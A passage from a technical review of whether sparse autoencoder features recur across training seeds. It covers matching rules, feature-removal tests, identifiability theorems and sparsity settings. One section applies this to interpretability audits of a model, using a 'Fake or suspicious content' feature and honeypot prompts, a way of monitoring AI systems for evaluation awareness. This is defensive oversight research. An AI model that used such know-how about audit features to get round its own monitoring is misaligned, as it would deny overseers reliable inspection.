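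A median doesn't show how poorly the worst pairs match. When Lim and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.5 in both other seeds, their prediction results barely changed, which suggests that poor pairs were either few or unremarkable. The check also covers only features that had already passed the cosine threshold, and correlations are unreliable for rare features.

### Whether removing either feature has the same effect

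Li tested matched features by their effects on the model. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, vision encoders that split an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector, which serves as a token. The results are therefore about images, and Li used L1 ReLU SAEs, whereas Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs.

The test has four steps:

1. Pair the features of two SAEs from different seeds by Hungarian matching on their decoder directions.
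2. Remove a feature by subtracting what it adds to every token at the SAE's layer, run the model's later layers, and record how the final output changes.
3. Do the same with its partner in the other SAE, on the same images.
4. Divide the squared difference between the two changes by the squared size of the first change.

Li called the result the output error and let a pair pass if it was at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. For example, a partner just passes if removing it changes the output in exactly the same direction but only half as much.

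Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and paired every sampled feature with its match in each of the other four. That gives 2,560 pairs per setting. A pair is "strong" in the table if its decoder and encoder cosines both exceed 0.7.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
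| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong pairs | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Share of strong pairs that pass | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 (8%) | 211 (33%) | 368 (58%) |

In these settings, every pair that passed was strong, meaning that its cosine similarity was above 0.7 on both the encoder and the decoder. But between 11% and 41% of strong pairs failed, so even the stricter matching rule used by Paulo and Belrose would have counted many features as shared although removing them had different effects.

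The shares barely changed when Li repeated the test on 500 new images, where 316, 1,045 and 1,783 pairs passed. The shares depend somewhat on the bound, which Li chose. At DINOv2 layer 6, 7.5% of pairs passed with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5. At DINOv2 layer 11, the shares were 61% and 75%.

The controls make it very unlikely that pairs pass by accident. Li matched features into SAEs with random decoder directions, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. In another control, Li kept the trained SAEs but gave each feature another feature's partner, and none of these 4,608 pairs passed.

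The most demanding control used SAEs trained on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real tokens. These vectors preserve which directions vary most but none of the finer structure of real activations, so this control tests the explanation that a random rotation leaves open. None of the 2,560 pairs passed at SigLIP layer 11, and one passed at DINOv2 layer 11. Li didn't train such SAEs for DINOv2 layer 6, the setting where the fewest real pairs passed.

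A pair might also fail because the second SAE has split the feature into several parts, none of which is a good match. Li tried replacing the single partner with up to eight features, and then with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. The best of these replacements raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 at DINOv2 layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11. Among pairs that weren't strong, at most 11 passed with the weighted sum in any setting. Splitting explains few of the failures, at least when the replacement has to reproduce one feature's contribution.

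The same features tend to pass repeatedly. At DINOv2 layer 6, one feature in 13 passed in all four other SAEs, whereas only about one in 5,000 would have done so if each pair had an independent 12% chance of passing. This is encouraging for a consensus set because it suggests that some features can be carried from run to run and that more seeds would help identify them.

It is unclear how far the percentages apply to language models. They vary almost sixfold across three vision settings. The setting with the most active features per token had the fewest passes, but it also used a different layer from the others. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark that compares cosine and optimal-transport matching across seeds by removing features and by substituting one for another, but they give none of its results.

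### How close a match has to be

The output test is slow because the later layers have to run again for every removal. Li therefore also measured the error at the SAE's own layer, using the formula from the previous section:

layer error = 1 + m² − 2mcρ

As before, c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the activations, and m is their relative size. Li's layer rule predicts a pass if this error is at most 0.25.

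The formula shows how good a match has to be. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when its derivative in m, which is 2m − 2cρ, equals zero. This happens at m = cρ, where the error is

1 + (cρ)² − 2(cρ)² = 1 − (cρ)²

This is at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least √0.75, or about 0.87. Neither c nor ρ can exceed 1, so each must also be at least 0.87, which rules out any pair at the usual threshold of 0.7. If c and ρ are equal, both must be at least 0.93.

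The sizes have to agree as well. Solving for m shows that it must lie within √((cρ)² − 0.75) of cρ. The cases below are arithmetic, not measurements:

| | c | ρ | m | cρ | Layer error | Layer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.855 | 1 + 1 − 1.71 = 0.29 | Fails |
| Pair 2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.9215 | 1 + 1.21 − 2.03 = 0.18 | Passes |

Most studies would count Pair 1 as an excellent match, but it fails however strongly the partner fires, because the smallest possible error is 1 − 0.855² = 0.27. Pair 2 passes if the partner fires between 0.61 and 1.24 times as strongly as the original (the ratio m). If m were 1.5, the error would be 0.49 and the pair would fail.

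This makes the median correlation of 0.90 that Lim and colleagues found less impressive. For features that rarely fire, ρ is almost equal to the correlation, and when ρ is 0.90, a pair needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 to satisfy the layer rule. Many of the stable features in their study could have a lower cosine and still comfortably pass both of their checks.

Li's data also point to a decoder threshold well above 0.7. Li used a fourth setting, reserved for development, to fit a rule based only on the decoder and encoder cosines. The best thresholds were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. In each of the three main settings, the rule wrongly predicted the result of the output test for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs. Most of these errors were pairs that the rule rejected but that passed the test.

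The layer rule made 23 to 34 errors on the same pairs. Li devised it after seeing the main results, which is a reason for some caution, but it still beat the cosine rule on new images and a new sample of features. It is also much faster than the output test. At DINOv2 layer 6, it added 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test.

A small layer error doesn't guarantee a small output error, because later layers can amplify a difference. Li found one pair with a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on images that weren't used to select it. An auditor who used only the layer rule would have wrongly treated those two features as interchangeable.

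Steering adds a fixed multiple of a feature's direction to every token, whether or not the feature is active there, so ρ no longer matters. At equal strength, the error at the layer is 2 − 2c, which is at most 0.25 if c is at least 0.875. Li suggests extending the output test to steering but did not run that experiment.

### What an auditor can claim

Suppose Anthropic had trained a second SAE for its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for a counterpart to the "Fake or suspicious content" feature. An average similarity far above the random level would show that the two SAEs had learned some of the same structure, but not whether this particular feature had a counterpart.

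If a feature's closest match in a second run has a decoder cosine similarity of 0.75, the auditor can conclude only that the second run found a related direction, and that the feature is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one seed.

A high activation correlation would support a stronger claim, that both features respond to much the same text. This matters when an auditor uses a feature to search transcripts, because the second SAE would then flag many of the same transcripts. The auditor would have to measure the correlation on honeypot prompts, where this feature fires often enough to estimate it.

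An auditor needs the removal test to support claims about cause. If removing either feature changed the model's output in nearly the same way on the honeypot prompts, the auditor could say that the effect of removal did not depend on which SAE supplied the feature. The auditor could first narrow the candidates with the layer rule, but should run the full test on the few features that support the audit's conclusions. A pass would apply only to removal on the kind of prompts tested, not to steering at some other strength.

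None of these checks shows that the label is right. To test whether features that pass also keep their meaning, Li tried to name each one after the type of object in the images on which it fired. More than nine in ten features got no name, which left too few for a proper comparison. Among the pairs in which both features had a name, the names matched in all 201 pairs that passed the output test, but also in 29 of the 30 that failed.

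## What share of features recurs when only the seed changes?

In the main studies of language models, between 30% and 75% of an SAE's features have a match in a second SAE trained from a different seed. The range is wide partly because researchers count matches differently and partly because the share depends on the model, the layer and the SAE's settings.

### Nine runs on Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on activations from the sixth-layer MLP of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. SAEs trained from two different seeds shared 42% of their features under a strict rule that required the encoder and decoder to agree on each match. They found 30% for Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with about 131,000 features. Both figures are the same in the January 2025 release and the version presented at ICLR 2026.

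They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the features in each run had no match in any of the other eight. This figure also stayed the same between versions.

If every feature had a 42% chance of a match in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would go unmatched in all eight runs. The actual share is 35%, so some features must be much more likely to recur than others. If the first pair of seeds was typical, the 65% of features with at least one match recur, on average, in about 0.42/0.65, or 65%, of the other runs.

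The unmatched share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds. A power law plus a constant fitted the decline much better than a power law alone, which suggests that some features would stay unmatched however many seeds they used. But the curve covers only two to nine seeds, so it is weak evidence about what would happen with fifty.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, enough to estimate each feature's probability of reappearing in another run. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 64 of them active on each token, and was trained on layer 7 activations from GPT-2's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They matched features by decoder cosine similarity alone, and called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 91 of the 95 other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most four.

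The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, with 52% of features stable and 10% unstable. The distribution has a high peak near 1, a smaller one near 0, and relatively little in between, but 38% of features are still neither stable nor unstable by these cut-offs. Their average probability must be between 0.59 and 0.67 for the overall average to be 0.75, so a typical one would be missing from about a third of runs.

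These in-between features raise the share counted as stable in studies with few seeds. Lim and colleagues used a three-seed rule, which counts a feature as stable if it has a match in both of two other runs, and found 64% stable on Pythia-70m with 64 active features per token. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.6 passes this rule 36% of the time but would never count as stable over 95 comparisons. The three-seed rule would classify roughly two thirds of the features in the GPT-2 SAEs as stable, instead of 52%. The two models' shares are therefore closer under the same rule than the reported 64% and 52%.

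The gap between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M is harder to explain. The average reappearance probability is also the expected share of features that one new run will match, so GPT-2's 75% is the figure to compare with Pythia-160M's 42%. The model and the number of features don't explain the gap by themselves, because Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a version of Pythia-160M and found 57% of features stable at layer 7. Each stable feature recurs in at least 95% of runs, so one new run should match at least 54% of all features.

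The other differences are the strict matching rule, the training text, the use of MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, and possibly the number of active features. Paulo and Belrose found that MLP features overlapped more between seeds than residual-stream features did in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia. The choice of activations could therefore account for part of the gap, though nobody has measured how much.

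### What moves the share

The table shows how the shares change with the SAE's settings. The numbers come from Gerasimov and colleagues, except in the second row. The last column shows which way the share of shared features moved when Paulo and Belrose made a similar change. Arrows follow the order in the first column.

| What changes | Model and layer | Stable | Unstable | Shared features in Paulo and Belrose |
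|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per token (k): 32 → 80 | GPT-2, layer 7 | 62% → 50% | 5% → 12% | Fall |
| k: 64 → 128 → 256 | Pythia-70m, layer 3 (Lim and colleagues) | 64% → 56% → 3% | – | Fall |
| Width: 16,384 → 65,536 | GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% → 39% | 22% → 9% | Fall |
| Width: 16,384 → 65,536 | GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% → 43% | 3% → 4% | Fall |
| Width: 16,384 → 65,536 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68% → 51% | 0.5% → 2% | Fall |
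| Layer: 4 → 7 → 10 | GPT-2 | 34% → 45% → 48% | 22% → 8% → 3% | Lower in early layers and the last |
| Layer: 7 → 12 → 18 | Gemma-2-2B | 65% → 56% → 68% | 4% → 1% → 0.5% | Lower in early layers and the last |
| Training tokens: 1 billion → 10 billion | GPT-2, layer 7 | Rises slowly | 10% → about 8% | Rise |
| Sparsity rule: TopK → L1 ReLU, about 63 active | GPT-2, layer 7 | 52% → 81% | 10% → 0.3% | Rise |

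The most consistent effect is that of k, the number of features an SAE allows to be active on each token. In all three studies, fewer features recurred when k was higher. The sharp drop in recurrence at k = 256 on Pythia-70m is partly due to features that rarely fire. Only 21% of the features in those SAEs fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, but even among these, only about 16% were stable.

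The smallest k is not always best, however. Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640 and chose the one with the highest PW-MCC, the average cosine over matched pairs. That was 20 on Pythia-160M but 80 on Gemma-2-2B, where 20 and 40 did worse. In their simulations with eight true features active in each data point, SAEs recovered the true directions best at k = 8, and recovery fell off faster below that value than above it.

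Width has a less regular effect than Paulo and Belrose's result implies. Gerasimov and colleagues made the SAE four times as wide in nine combinations of model and layer. The stable share fell in seven and rose in two, both at layer 4. The unstable share rose in five and fell in four. One outlier was layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where the unstable share went from 10% with 32,768 features to 47% with 65,536.

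The number of stable features can also rise while their share falls. On layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the stable share dropped from 68% to 51% in the wider SAE, but the number of stable features rose from about 11,200 to 33,400. An auditor who keeps only recurring features would therefore have about three times as many to work with in the wider SAE, but would discard a larger share of its features.

Small differences in these shares deserve little weight. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues report a stable share of 52% in their comparison of sparsity rules but 45% in their comparison of layers and widths. This 7-point gap is as large as many of the width effects. The fall in GPT-2's unstable share from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10 is much larger than this gap, too large to dismiss.

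### What more training data does

Longer training increases the share of SAE features that recur across seeds, but with diminishing returns. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share dropped early and then levelled off near 8%, falling only about two percentage points between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. The stable share was still rising at the end, but more and more slowly.

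Short training can make features look much less reproducible than they would after longer training. Lim and colleagues found that 15% of the features they could label were stable at 50 million tokens, compared with 76% at 1 billion. The 76% is higher than the 64% in the table because these percentages leave out features that matched in only one of the other two runs. Short training or a large k might explain why Jedryszek and Crook matched fewer than 10% of TopK features on the same model.

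Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs before its features settle. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched each one to a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. They used two sparsity rules, L1 ReLU and BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

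| Training tokens | BatchTopK features shared with the reference | L1 ReLU features shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, but the share of BatchTopK features that matched the reference rose by 12 points between 25 and 50 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The diminishing returns in the title therefore apply to the SAEs' overall performance, not to their individual features. An auditor who stopped training when reconstruction stopped improving would probably have stopped too early to get reproducible features.

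These percentages come from changing the amount of data, so they don't measure agreement between seeds. The runs probably started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both lists (2782 in one case and 1507 in the other). If the starting weights were different, the chance of a matched feature having the same position would be less than one in ten thousand. If they were the same, that would have made the two SAEs more alike, and different seeds would probably have agreed less.

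The same study includes a proof that an SAE trained on a fraction of the data ends up with the same features as one trained on all of it, as both amounts grow. One condition is that the best possible solutions all contain the same features. More data can't help where that condition fails, which would be consistent with the plateau near 8% on GPT-2.

### The disagreement over TopK

Song and colleagues conclude that high consistency is attainable and that TopK SAEs are the most consistent. The other two groups that compared TopK with L1 ReLU (Paulo and Belrose; Gerasimov and colleagues) found TopK less stable. Accounting for differences between their measures resolves only part of this conflict.

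A PW-MCC of 0.80 is consistent with a stable share of about half, since an average of 0.80 doesn't determine how many pairs reach 0.7. The two measures come from nearly the same place in one model. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with TopK SAEs of 65,536 features, Song and colleagues obtained a PW-MCC of 0.79, while Gerasimov and colleagues found 48% of features stable and 2% unstable. These results could both hold for the same SAEs, because a feature that matches in 80% of runs raises the average without being stable.

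The ranking of the sparsity rules is a different matter, because changing the measure should not turn the best rule into the worst:

| Sparsity rule | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M (Song and colleagues) | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B (Song and colleagues) | Stable share, GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62% |
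| L1 ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% |

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets activations below it to zero. The GPT-2 column uses SAEs with 58 to 64 active features per token. Paulo and Belrose's results agree with this column. On GPT-2, they found more overlap with L1 ReLU than with TopK, even when they controlled for sparsity. They also cite earlier work by Leask and colleagues and by Braun and colleagues, who found that smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features between seeds.

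Dead features, which never fire, are one likely cause. PW-MCC averages over every feature in the dictionary, including those that training has barely updated. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found more dead and very rare features in their L1 ReLU SAEs than in their TopK SAEs, which they say lowers the score. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, used an extra loss term that reactivates dead features by training them to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE misses.

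If dead features alone explained the L1 ReLU SAE's average cosine of 0.47, about half of its dictionary would have to be dead. This rough estimate assumes that its working features match as well as those of the TopK SAE, at 0.82, and that its dead features match only as well as random ones, at about 0.15 for dictionaries of this size. Half is possible, but it is a lot. Rare features would account for some of the gap, because they match poorly even with TopK. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the rarest group of matched pairs had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group.

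The number of active features may also matter. Gerasimov and colleagues compared TopK with k = 64 to an L1 ReLU SAE with 62 active features per token. Song and colleagues picked the most consistent setting for each rule separately, so the SAEs they compared could differ greatly in sparsity. Ghosh and colleagues used the same open-source training code and the same six L1 penalties as Song and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, and their ReLU SAE with the weakest penalty had about 1,290 active features per token. Song and colleagues' best L1 ReLU SAE on that model used a penalty 2.5 times as strong, so it was presumably sparser, but it may still have been much denser than the TopK SAE with k = 80. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues' best L1 penalty was the strongest they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher.

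SAEs should also be compared at equal reconstruction, since L1 ReLU SAEs reconstruct less well at the same sparsity. On GPT-2, the L1 ReLU SAE with 62 active features captured 83% of the variance in the activations, while the TopK SAE with 64 captured 89%. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but their table suggests that this explains only part of the difference in stability. An L1 ReLU SAE with 91 active features captured 86% of the variance, the same as a TopK SAE with k = 32, but 76% of its features were stable, compared with 62% for TopK. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features and a TopK SAE with k = 80 both captured 90% of the variance, but 4% of the JumpReLU features were unstable, compared with 12% for TopK.

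Song and colleagues have a theoretical argument for TopK too. Suppose that no two different combinations of k features in a dictionary produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries both reproduce a rich enough set of data exactly, with k features active each time, a known theorem says they must contain the same features up to order and scale. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

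k × C(n, k)²

data points, where n is the width and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. For the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, with n = 16,384 and k = 20, that comes to about 10¹³³ points, far more than any training run could contain. Nor do SAEs on language models reproduce their data exactly.

The theorem gives an amount of data that is sufficient, but less may be enough. Song and colleagues simulated eight-dimensional vectors, each combining three of 16 true directions. The formula gives about 940,000 points for this case, but TopK SAEs trained on only 50,000 recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard L1 SAEs.

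In that simulation, the TopK SAE was given the right number of features and the right k, which nobody can guarantee for a language model. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features for 80 true directions, it still recovered the directions well, at 0.95, but agreement between two seeds was only 0.77. With 80 features for 800 true directions, agreement fell to 0.60. The simulation is good evidence that TopK can be highly consistent under ideal conditions, but only weak evidence that it beats L1 ReLU on real activations.

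On balance, the evidence favors the view that L1 ReLU features recur more often, because two groups found this at controlled sparsity and one had enough runs to measure individual features. But nobody has shown why Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking on two models. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that the ranking depends heavily on the details of training. Computing both measures on the same SAEs, with equal numbers of active features and dead features excluded, would probably settle the question.

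### Same text, same order

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each calculated their shares from runs trained on the same text in the same order. Song and colleagues say their runs differed only in the initialization seed, and they list changes in the training data among the sources of variation they did not systematically test.

Lim and colleagues suspect that training on data in the same order helps features match, and the way SAEs learn gives some reason to agree. Each batch of tokens pushes the features towards whatever the SAE currently reconstructs badly. If two runs use the same batches at the same steps, their half-formed features receive similar pushes at similar times. In the GPT-2 runs, the extra loss term trained dead features on errors from a batch that was the same in every run, which could strengthen the effect.

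It is unclear how much this inflates the shares. Measuring it would take one set of runs that differ only in text order and another that differ in both order and seed. If changing the order as well as the seed lowered the average reappearance probability on GPT-2 from 0.75 to 0.70, the limitation would hardly matter, but if it fell to 0.50, an auditor could expect far fewer features to reappear in a second SAE.

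Some evidence suggests that the training text matters. Cho and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Gerasimov and colleagues, argue that ordinary training text is partly unlike anything the language model would produce. They report that SAEs trained on text generated by the model agree better across seeds. Each comparison was still between SAEs trained on the same text, so it doesn't show how well SAEs trained on different texts would agree. Ghosh and colleagues come closer to testing this. They found that only 29% of BatchTopK features were shared between SAEs trained on amounts of data that differed tenfold, probably from the same starting weights. But the SAE trained on less data had also learned less, and a fair test would use two different texts of equal length.

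An auditor who uses somebody else's SAE as the second run should also check whether it started from the same weights as the first. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably helped another group match features between neighbouring layers of those models. Auditors who train their own SAEs can avoid sharing starting weights or text order between runs by changing the seed and reshuffling the text each time, which adds almost nothing to the cost of training. They should then expect fewer features to recur than the published shares suggest.

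## Why do different seeds give different features?

Changing the starting weights could change the features in two ways. Several dictionaries might fit the activations equally well, and the seed would then determine which one training reaches. Or one dictionary might fit best, but training might not reach it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a loss function with many local optima, which is compatible with both explanations. The difference matters to an auditor because a feature missing from a second run could be an arbitrary product of the first seed or a real part of the model that the second run did not learn.

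### When only one dictionary fits

Song and colleagues ask when two runs would have to agree. Their theoretical case for TopK adapts a 2015 theorem by Hillar and Sommer, which applies to dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition. Let D be a decoder matrix with n columns, one per feature, and let z and z′ be lists of activations with at most k non-zero entries each. D satisfies the condition at sparsity k if, for all such lists,

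Dz = Dz′ implies z = z′

The condition means that no vector has two different descriptions that each use at most k features. It holds exactly when spark(D) > 2k, where the spark of D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. A set of columns is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If 2k or fewer columns were dependent, moving half the terms of such a sum to the other side of the equation would give two descriptions of one vector, each with at most k features.

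The example at the start of this report had the features p = (1, 0), q = (0, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Since 0.6p + 0.8q − r = 0, their spark is 3. The condition holds for k = 1, because 3 is more than 2, but fails for k = 2, because 3 is less than 4. When two features are allowed, r alone and the mixture 0.6p + 0.8q both reconstruct the vector (0.6, 0.8) perfectly.

If D and D′ both satisfy the condition, and D′ can reproduce every vector that D produces from a suitable set of activation lists, using at most k features each time, the theorem says that

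D′ = D P Λ

where P reorders the columns and Λ multiplies each one by a non-zero number. SAE directions have length 1, so the two dictionaries must contain the same features in a different order, perhaps with some signs reversed. Every feature would recur in every run.

SAEs trained on language models meet few of the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | Status in practice |
|---|---|
| At most k features are active | True of TopK SAEs by design, but not of L1 ReLU SAEs |
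| The SAE reproduces its data exactly | False: TopK SAEs with k = 64 captured 89% of the variance on GPT-2 |
| The dictionary satisfies the spark condition | Researchers can test it only approximately |
| The data contain the required activation lists | Nobody can check, because the true activations are unknown |

Song and colleagues derive the spark condition by assuming that decoding any list of k activations and then encoding the result returns the original list. Two different lists then can't decode to the same vector, because the encoder gives only one output per vector. Researchers can test this assumption on a sample of lists, but no sample covers every combination of features.

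The condition also limits k to at most d/2, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent and so the spark is at most d + 1. In Pythia-70m, h has 512 entries, so the SAEs with k = 256, in which only 3% of features were stable, are exactly at this limit. That may be a coincidence, but it fits the wider finding that fewer features recur as k rises.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out another obstacle. Earlier work found that SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite features, because most SAEs don't allow negative activations. Two exact opposites add up to zero, so a dictionary that contains them has a spark of 2 and breaks the condition at every k.

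Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, no accurate encoder is unique. If a continuous encoder for such a dictionary activates at most k features, keeps the reconstruction error below some bound and uses every feature on some inputs, then another continuous encoder is just as accurate but activates different features on a non-zero share of the inputs. This doesn't apply to every SAE, so it doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which assumes both the spark condition and exact reconstruction.

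The result means that two runs could learn identical decoder directions and still activate different features on the same text. Nelson and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement for TopK SAEs with k = 40 on Pythia-160M. The matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but two runs shared only about 23 of their 40 active features. That is an overlap of 0.40, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number active in either run. Replacing the encoders with a standard sparse-coding solver lowered the overlap to 0.35, so a weak encoder is probably not the main problem. But some of the disagreement must come from directions that don't match, so these numbers don't isolate the effect in the proof.

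Nelson and colleagues also have a positive theorem that needs less than the spark condition. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

only for combinations of features that actually occur, namely those active on either of two inputs. This holds with a small δ when those features are nearly perpendicular. If the features also occur in varied enough combinations, two accurate SAEs must have nearly the same directions and activations, and the remaining difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

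### Too many features or too few

Even if a model has one true set of features, an SAE of the wrong width may not converge on it. In simulations by Song and colleagues, an SAE with 160 features for 80 true ones had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between seeds. For an SAE with 80 features for 800 true ones, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60.

The two simulations used different numbers of true features, so the wide SAE's higher scores don't prove that having too many learned features is less harmful than having too few. In the wide SAE, several learned features closely resembled each true one. Song and colleagues argue that this led different runs to learn different but equally valid copies. The narrow SAE had no room for most of the true features.

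The gap between 0.95 and 0.77 arises partly because the two averages cover different features. The comparison with the truth pairs each of the 80 true features with one learned feature and leaves out the other 80 learned features, while the comparison between seeds includes all 160. If the 80 good features matched between seeds at about 0.9, the other 80 would need to average only a little over 0.6 for the overall average to be 0.77. An auditor who could pick out the good features would therefore see agreement above 0.77.

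In language, some concepts are far more common than others. Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into ten equal groups, with the second group half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In an SAE with 80 features, each group's share of the features was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most frequent group gets about 36 of the 80 features and the rarest gets fewer than two, a ratio of 22 to 1 when the frequencies differ by 10 to 1. A single SAE could therefore have more features than it needs for common concepts and too few for rare ones.

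Paulo and Belrose found a feature on Pythia-160M that looks like the result of such a shortage. It fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in another seed had a cosine similarity of 0.10, and that match's explanation was about characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

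Rare features generally recur less often. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But frequency doesn't fully explain recurrence. Paulo and Belrose found that the most common features recurred in all nine runs and the rarest appeared in only one, but many features found in only one run fired more often than some found in all nine.

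Making SAEs wider lowered the stable share in seven of the nine comparisons that Gerasimov and colleagues made. This is also hard to explain if seeds disagree because SAEs have too few features, since widening them should then raise the share. Song and colleagues could reply that the extra features went to common concepts that already had enough. That reply is plausible, but it makes their explanation hard to test from overall shares alone.

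### Different axes for the same region

Gerasimov and colleagues favour another explanation, in which two runs find the same region of activation space but describe it with different directions. Suppose run A describes a plane with the directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and run B with b₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and b₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). Then

(0.4, 2.2) = 0.4a₁ + 2.2a₂ = 2b₁ + 1b₂

Both runs reconstruct this vector perfectly with two active features, so their TopK loss is the same. The closest match for a₂ is b₁, with a cosine of 0.8. The closest match for a₁ is also b₁, but with a cosine of only 0.6, so a₁ counts as an orphan even though run B covers the same plane.

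To see whether this could make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues simulated 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs with k = 8 from several seeds. The 80 unrelated features recurred almost every time and closely matched the true ones. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, although the SAEs learned a similar region for them across seeds. This split fits the spark condition, which requires a spark above 16. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of those 20 features is at most 3.

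Different choices of axes within the plane can't fully explain a figure as low as 0.25. At the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, two features match if they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so four features spaced evenly around the plane would match every direction in it. Either each SAE used only one or two features for the plane, or the learned features pointed partly outside it.

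The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the simulation. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the unstable features, which is roughly the number of dimensions their decoder directions fill. It was about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for the stable features. There are also far fewer unstable features, which would by itself lower their effective rank somewhat. So the unstable features do occupy a smaller region, but that region has far more dimensions than a plane.

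Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether this region recurs. The r directions that best summarise one run's unstable features captured almost as much of the variation among a second run's unstable features as the second run's own best r directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions also worked about equally well on other seeds. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was about 0.73 for features that never reappeared, compared with below 0.2 for calling every feature unstable.

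Two large regions overlap substantially even by chance, so the measured overlap should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) makes this comparison for a different group of GPT-2 features, whose directions span 455 dimensions. On a scale where 1 means identical regions, the regions from different seeds scored 0.68, while random regions of the same size would score 0.59. The regions could also overlap because both SAEs concentrate on the directions in which activations vary most. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove that every unstable feature comes from a choice of axes.

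### A direction that every run rebuilds differently

Delisle and Tan found a clearer case of this ambiguity in real models. A few extremely large activations can make most of the variance lie along a single direction, the first principal component. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, this component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

Let v be this direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, and suppose an SAE has the two features

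d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u and d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

The SAE can rebuild av, where a is positive, by giving both features the activation a/(2 cos θ). The parts along u cancel and the error is zero. This works for any u and any angle θ below 90 degrees, so infinitely many TopK SAEs are equally good.

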